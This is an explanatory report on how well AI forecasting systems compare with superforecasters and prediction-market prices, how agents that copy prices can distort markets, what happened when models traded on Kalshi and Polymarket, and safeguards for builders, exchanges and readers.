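The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters, and one may be more accurate than market prices. Most AI forecasters are still less accurate than the market price, and many owe much of their accuracy to copying it. Agents that read a price, move their forecasts towards it and then trade can make the price less accurate, even if each agent behaves sensibly. In the largest real-money test, all six models lost money on Kalshi, including some that had elsewhere forecast about as well as the market.

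### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are about data series such as stock prices, and half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. ForecastBench compares the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

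The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting platforms.

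However, the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 contest, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company,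 reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

Market prices are a harder standard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for multiple tests. The tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in ForecastBench's prompts. Even so, 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than a program that copied the older price.

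Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market price. With so many entries, luck alone could produce about two such results. But other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to judge each on its own. Judged that way, both results are statistically significant.

Cassi's result is good evidence that an AI agent could make some prices more accurate, and *AIA Forecaster* provides further evidence. On ForecastBench's market questions, its system had a Brier score of 0.075 by itself and 0.079 when combined with the price, so the price added nothing useful. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI's forecast, but combining the two still improved on the price. ForecastBench includes many questions from sites where people don't bet real money,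 so the best AI forecasters may improve prices most in markets with few well-funded traders.

Some owners say they are already profiting from such an advantage. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one start-up founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

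Ordinary models seem to add much less to the market price than these specialised systems do. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much a forecast improves on the price when the two are combined. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a model's forecast reduced log error by about 0.001, which is like raising the probability given to the correct outcome from 60% to 60.06%. Newer models did no better than older ones. In the one round with human data, adding superforecasters' forecasts reduced log error by about 0.09, like going from 60% to nearly 66%.

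Vaticinus builds forecasting systems, and its human comparison uses only 56 questions. It also found that systems designed to do research did somewhat better than models with standard prompts, though it considers that result fragile. This difference may explain why its conclusion is much more pessimistic than the results for Cassi and AIA. An owner who connects an ordinary chatbot to an exchange cannot assume it will have the same advantage over the market as a specialised system.

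### How agents can count the same evidence many times

Suppose an agent estimates a probability s from the news, sees a market price p, and gives the price 80% of the weight:

new forecast = 0.8p + 0.2s

This is the best weight for an agent acting alone if the price is typically off by 5 percentage points, the agent's own estimate is typically off by 10, and the two errors are unrelated.

Now suppose ten such agents see a price of 50 cents at the same time. Their own estimates average 70%, but after they take the price into account, their forecasts average 54%. Someone who sees them agree on roughly 54% may conclude that the market is about right, although the agents' own evidence points to a much higher probability.

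Because all ten agents' new forecasts include the same market price, their errors have a correlation of 0.80, even if the errors in the agents' own estimates are unrelated. Together, the ten forecasts contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Their average is typically off by 4.0 points, compared with 4.5 for a single agent's forecast. Combining all ten original estimates with the price would reduce the typical error to 2.7 points.

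If the agents trade one after another, they can have too much influence instead of too little. Suppose they all use the same model and read the same news, so each one's own estimate is 70%:

1. The first agent sees a price of 50 cents and raises its forecast to 54%. It buys Yes until the price reaches 54 cents.
2. The second agent sees 54 cents and treats the whole price as other people's evidence. It cannot tell that the last four cents came from a copy of itself. Its new forecast is 57.2%, so it buys until the price reaches 57.2 cents.
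3. The other eight agents do the same, and the price ends at 67.9 cents.

Only the first purchase contained new information. Each agent gave the shared estimate a weight of 20%, but the estimate ended up with 89% of the weight in the price. If 20% was the right weight, the price should have stopped at 54 cents.

A single agent can make this mistake if it doesn't account for how its own orders moved the price. If it made a new forecast every half hour and nobody traded against it, it would push the price from 50 to almost 68 cents in five hours without any new information.

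The damage depends on how much the agents' own errors overlap. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, after ten agents trade in turn.

| Correlation between the agents' own errors | Price before trading | Price after trading | Best use of the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.70 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Reading the price and trading on it works well when the agents have independent estimates, but in this example, trading makes the price worse once the correlation exceeds about 0.20. Begin and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models, though they used questions about common misconceptions.

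The example is more extreme than most real markets because nobody trades against the agents, and each agent buys until the price equals its forecast. In a real market, other traders would sell if the price rose too far, and a cautious agent would stop buying earlier. But no fixed weight on the price is safe in every market, because the safe weight depends on how much of the latest price movement came from similar agents, and the price alone doesn't show that.

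### How much AI forecasters rely on prices

Developers have good reason to show their models the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied bets on which words companies would use in earnings calls, and found that models were much better calibrated when prompted to take the price into account.

Some models give forecasts that barely differ from the market prices they are shown. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market forecasts in its prompt. GPT-4.5 repeated the market forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market's. Staying this close to the market put it ahead of newer models on market questions, so its high rank was weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

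ForecastBench also runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100:

| Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 |

Almost all of these models' advantage over a coin flip came from the market price, and they would have done better by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast. But the baseline models have no search tools, so the test probably understates how well a research system can forecast without a price.

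Models that can search may find market prices themselves. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, and for another it cited Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from interest-rate futures. If such a system trades on Polymarket, much of its seemingly independent evidence is the price it is trading against.

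*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models given market data stayed near the market's probabilities, but tended to give lower probabilities when the market was almost certain. An agent that forecasts 90% when the Yes price is a well-calibrated 97 cents will wrongly rate the No contract as underpriced.

People use prices in much the same way. ForecastBench's superforecasters saw the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The superforecasters still added their own information, so seeing the price does not prevent a forecaster from improving on it.

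### Why trading profit is a poor test of forecasting

An agent's profit depends on its timing, bet sizes, fees and luck as well as its forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) therefore had agents submit probabilities for Polymarket questions without placing bets. Each agent first submitted a cryptographic hash of its forecasts and revealed the numbers after the deadline, so agents could not copy one another or change their answers.

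They scored each forecast f by how much it improved on the market price b, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Alpha Score = (b − x)² − (f − x)²

If the price is 0.60 and the agent forecasts 0.80, it scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it does not. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. The score is proper, like the Brier score, and an agent cannot improve it by betting more.

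Luck still affects the score a lot. If an agent typically disagrees with the price by 15 points, it takes about 350 forecasts to reliably detect a true advantage of 0.02, and about 5,600 to detect one of 0.005. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov collected roughly 350 forecasts from each of five models between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.003 to 0.005 above the market, but chance could explain all three results.

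Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7 scored slightly below the market. Their written reasoning showed that they relied heavily on the market price, so they seem to have copied it and added errors. GLM-4.7 was well calibrated and would have looked like a good forecaster on that measure alone, but it was worse than the market at separating events that happened from events that did not.

An agent can also score below zero and still be useful. Suppose the price is typically off by 5 points, an agent's forecast is typically off by 8, and their errors are unrelated. The agent's average Alpha Score is about −0.004, which is worse than copying the price, yet the best mix of the two is typically off by 4.2 points. Vaticinus points out that when all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score never changes their ranking. To find out whether a forecaster adds something new, a benchmark has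 to test whether combining its forecasts with the price is more accurate than using the price alone.

None of these scores tests whether an agent can trade, so developers need both kinds of test.

### What happened when AI models traded

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, starting on 12 January 2026. The models could search the web and made new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Each could put no more than 15% of its account into one market. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money.

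Five of the six models came from the same families as those in *Foresight Arena*, although the Grok model that traded was a fast version. The table compares their forecasting scores with their trading results.

| Model | Alpha Score | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | −30.5% | −1.81% |
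| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | −30.8% | 0.00% |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | −16.0% | −0.09% |

GLM-4.7 was the worst forecaster but lost the least on Kalshi, so it would be misleading to rank these models as forecasters by their profits. The table doesn't show that better forecasters trade worse, because the two tests used different questions and the differences in forecasting were small.

The Polymarket results are even harder to interpret. Grok 4.1 had the best return because it never traded. The sixth model, an early version of Grok 4.20, won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even.

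During the four weeks when the models had accounts on both exchanges, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. They could search all of Polymarket's markets, but on Kalshi they could choose only from a fixed list of 29 types. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the loss on Polymarket was smaller because the models chose better markets or because prices there were more favourable. The models also made about three times as many trades per week on Kalshi. The gap between the bid and the ask is often 2 to 5 cents, so an agent that repeatedly reverses its positions can lose money quickly. Without a random trader for comparison, it is unclear how much of the loss came from these trading costs.

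*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026. The AI agent ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and had access to prices and its own positions but not to the news.

| Trader | Profit or loss | Contracts traded | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |
| Random orders | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2 cents |
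| Simple rule | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3 cents |

The model lost over twenty times as much as the random trader, but slightly less per contract. Its total loss was large mainly because it traded often, even though it was warned about fees and told to be conservative. The simple rule was to buy after unusual price falls and sell after unusual rises. Nearly all its profit came from one bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence of whether the rule would work elsewhere.

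The largest of these tests, *TruthTensor* (Shahabi, Graham and Isah, 2026), simulated trades at Polymarket prices for 30 days from December 2025. All eight models lost money, with total losses ranging from $2.6 million for Gemini 3 Pro to $14.3 million for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These totals cover tens of thousands of agents per model, each with $6,000 in simulated money. The average loss per agent ranged from $37 for Kimi K2 Thinking to $195 for Claude.

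The rules of the simulation probably caused some of these losses. Every bet had to be between $100 and $200, however small the agent's advantage. Agents also had to close any position that fell by 5%, so an agent that bought at 40 cents had to sell after a two-cent drop. Kimi lost the least per agent, possibly because it traded less. It failed to return a valid answer in time more often than any other model.

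These benchmarks show that the models tested traded poorly under these conditions, but not that they made prices less accurate. The two simulations could not affect real prices, and Zhang and colleagues say that their agents' positions were too small to do so. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. A specialised system such as Cassi's might do much better, especially if ordinary code controlled its bets.

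### Safeguards for builders, exchanges and readers

No single safeguard covers all of these failures. The table separates direct tests from indirect evidence, such as a comparison between markets that also differed in other ways.

| Who applies it | Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Record a forecast before showing the price | Copying the price | Errors that agents share | Partly tested |
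| Builders | Calculate bets with a formula | Bets that contradict forecasts | Overconfident forecasts | Tested outside markets |
| Builders | Check related forecasts before ordering | Forecasts that contradict one another | Forecasts that fit together but are wrong | Tested on forecasts |
| Exchanges | Label automated accounts | Mistaking an agent's trade for a person's | Accounts that share a model | Indirect |
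| Exchanges | Monitor error correlation | Many agents making the same mistake | Mistakes that people and models share | Proposed by Begin and colleagues |
| Exchanges | Limit positions in thin markets | One trader moving the price too far | Many small accounts making the same error | Inconclusive |
| Readers | Check the market's depth | Distorted prices in small markets | Shared errors in large markets | Indirect |
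| Readers | Compare several sources | Errors in one market | Sources that copy one another | Indirect |

ForecastBench's paired test shows how much accuracy a basic model loses without the market price. A builder can save the model's own forecast before revealing the price, then have ordinary code combine the two using a weight that worked on past questions. The saved forecasts also show whether the model adds anything to the price. The builder has to keep prices out of the model's search results because, as Bastani and colleagues warn, capable models may look them up without being asked. The builder should also subtract price movements caused by the agent's own orders.

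The best test of calculating bets with a formula used Wang and colleagues' exam questions, and a fixed rule helped every model compared. But a formula still produces bets that are too large when the forecasts are overconfident, so builders should first correct the forecasts using the model's past results. A limit on bet size is a useful backstop, but *Prediction Arena*'s 15% limit did not prevent large losses, because the models could lose a little on each of hundreds of trades. Requiring a minimum expected profit after fees and spreads would address that problem more directly.

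Yuan and colleagues got mixed results from correcting contradictory forecasts, so a safer use of the consistency check is to cancel or shrink an order when related forecasts conflict.

Builders can also test an agent with simulated money first, but the results may look too good. Zhang and colleagues note that their simulated trades always went through, whereas exchanges often rejected live orders because nobody was willing to trade at that price. In three days of simulated trading on Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%, but the test was too short to show much about either model.

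An exchange label that reads only "automated" would be of limited use. In the ten-agent example, the second agent needs to know that the first used the same model, not just that it was a program. Exchanges would have to ask owners which model they use, and some would give false or outdated answers. A label could also backfire if people trust an AI agent's trades too much.

Monitoring error correlation would require forecasts as well as trades, because two agents that buy the same contract may have made the same mistake or may both have correctly seen that it was underpriced. An exchange could ask a sample of agents for forecasts before they see the price, compare their errors over many settled contracts, and publish the effective number of independent forecasters. Readers could then see when heavy trading reflects only a few independent opinions.

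Position limits restrain a mistaken agent, but they also restrain well-informed traders who want to correct its errors. PredictIt, which had a low limit on each trader's position in 2024, gave Trump a lower chance of winning that year's presidential election than Kalshi or Polymarket did, but one election isn't enough to tell which market was more accurate. Until there is better evidence, strict limits make most sense in markets where one account could easily dominate the price.

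Readers can check the order book to see how much money would move the price by five cents. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets with more traders recovered faster from artificial price changes. But depth gives no protection when most of the money follows the same wrong forecast. Prices on a second exchange may not help either, because Kalshi's presidential price closely followed Polymarket's. An AI forecast is a useful second source only if the forecaster worked without the price, or at least reports how far it adjusted the forecast towards the price.
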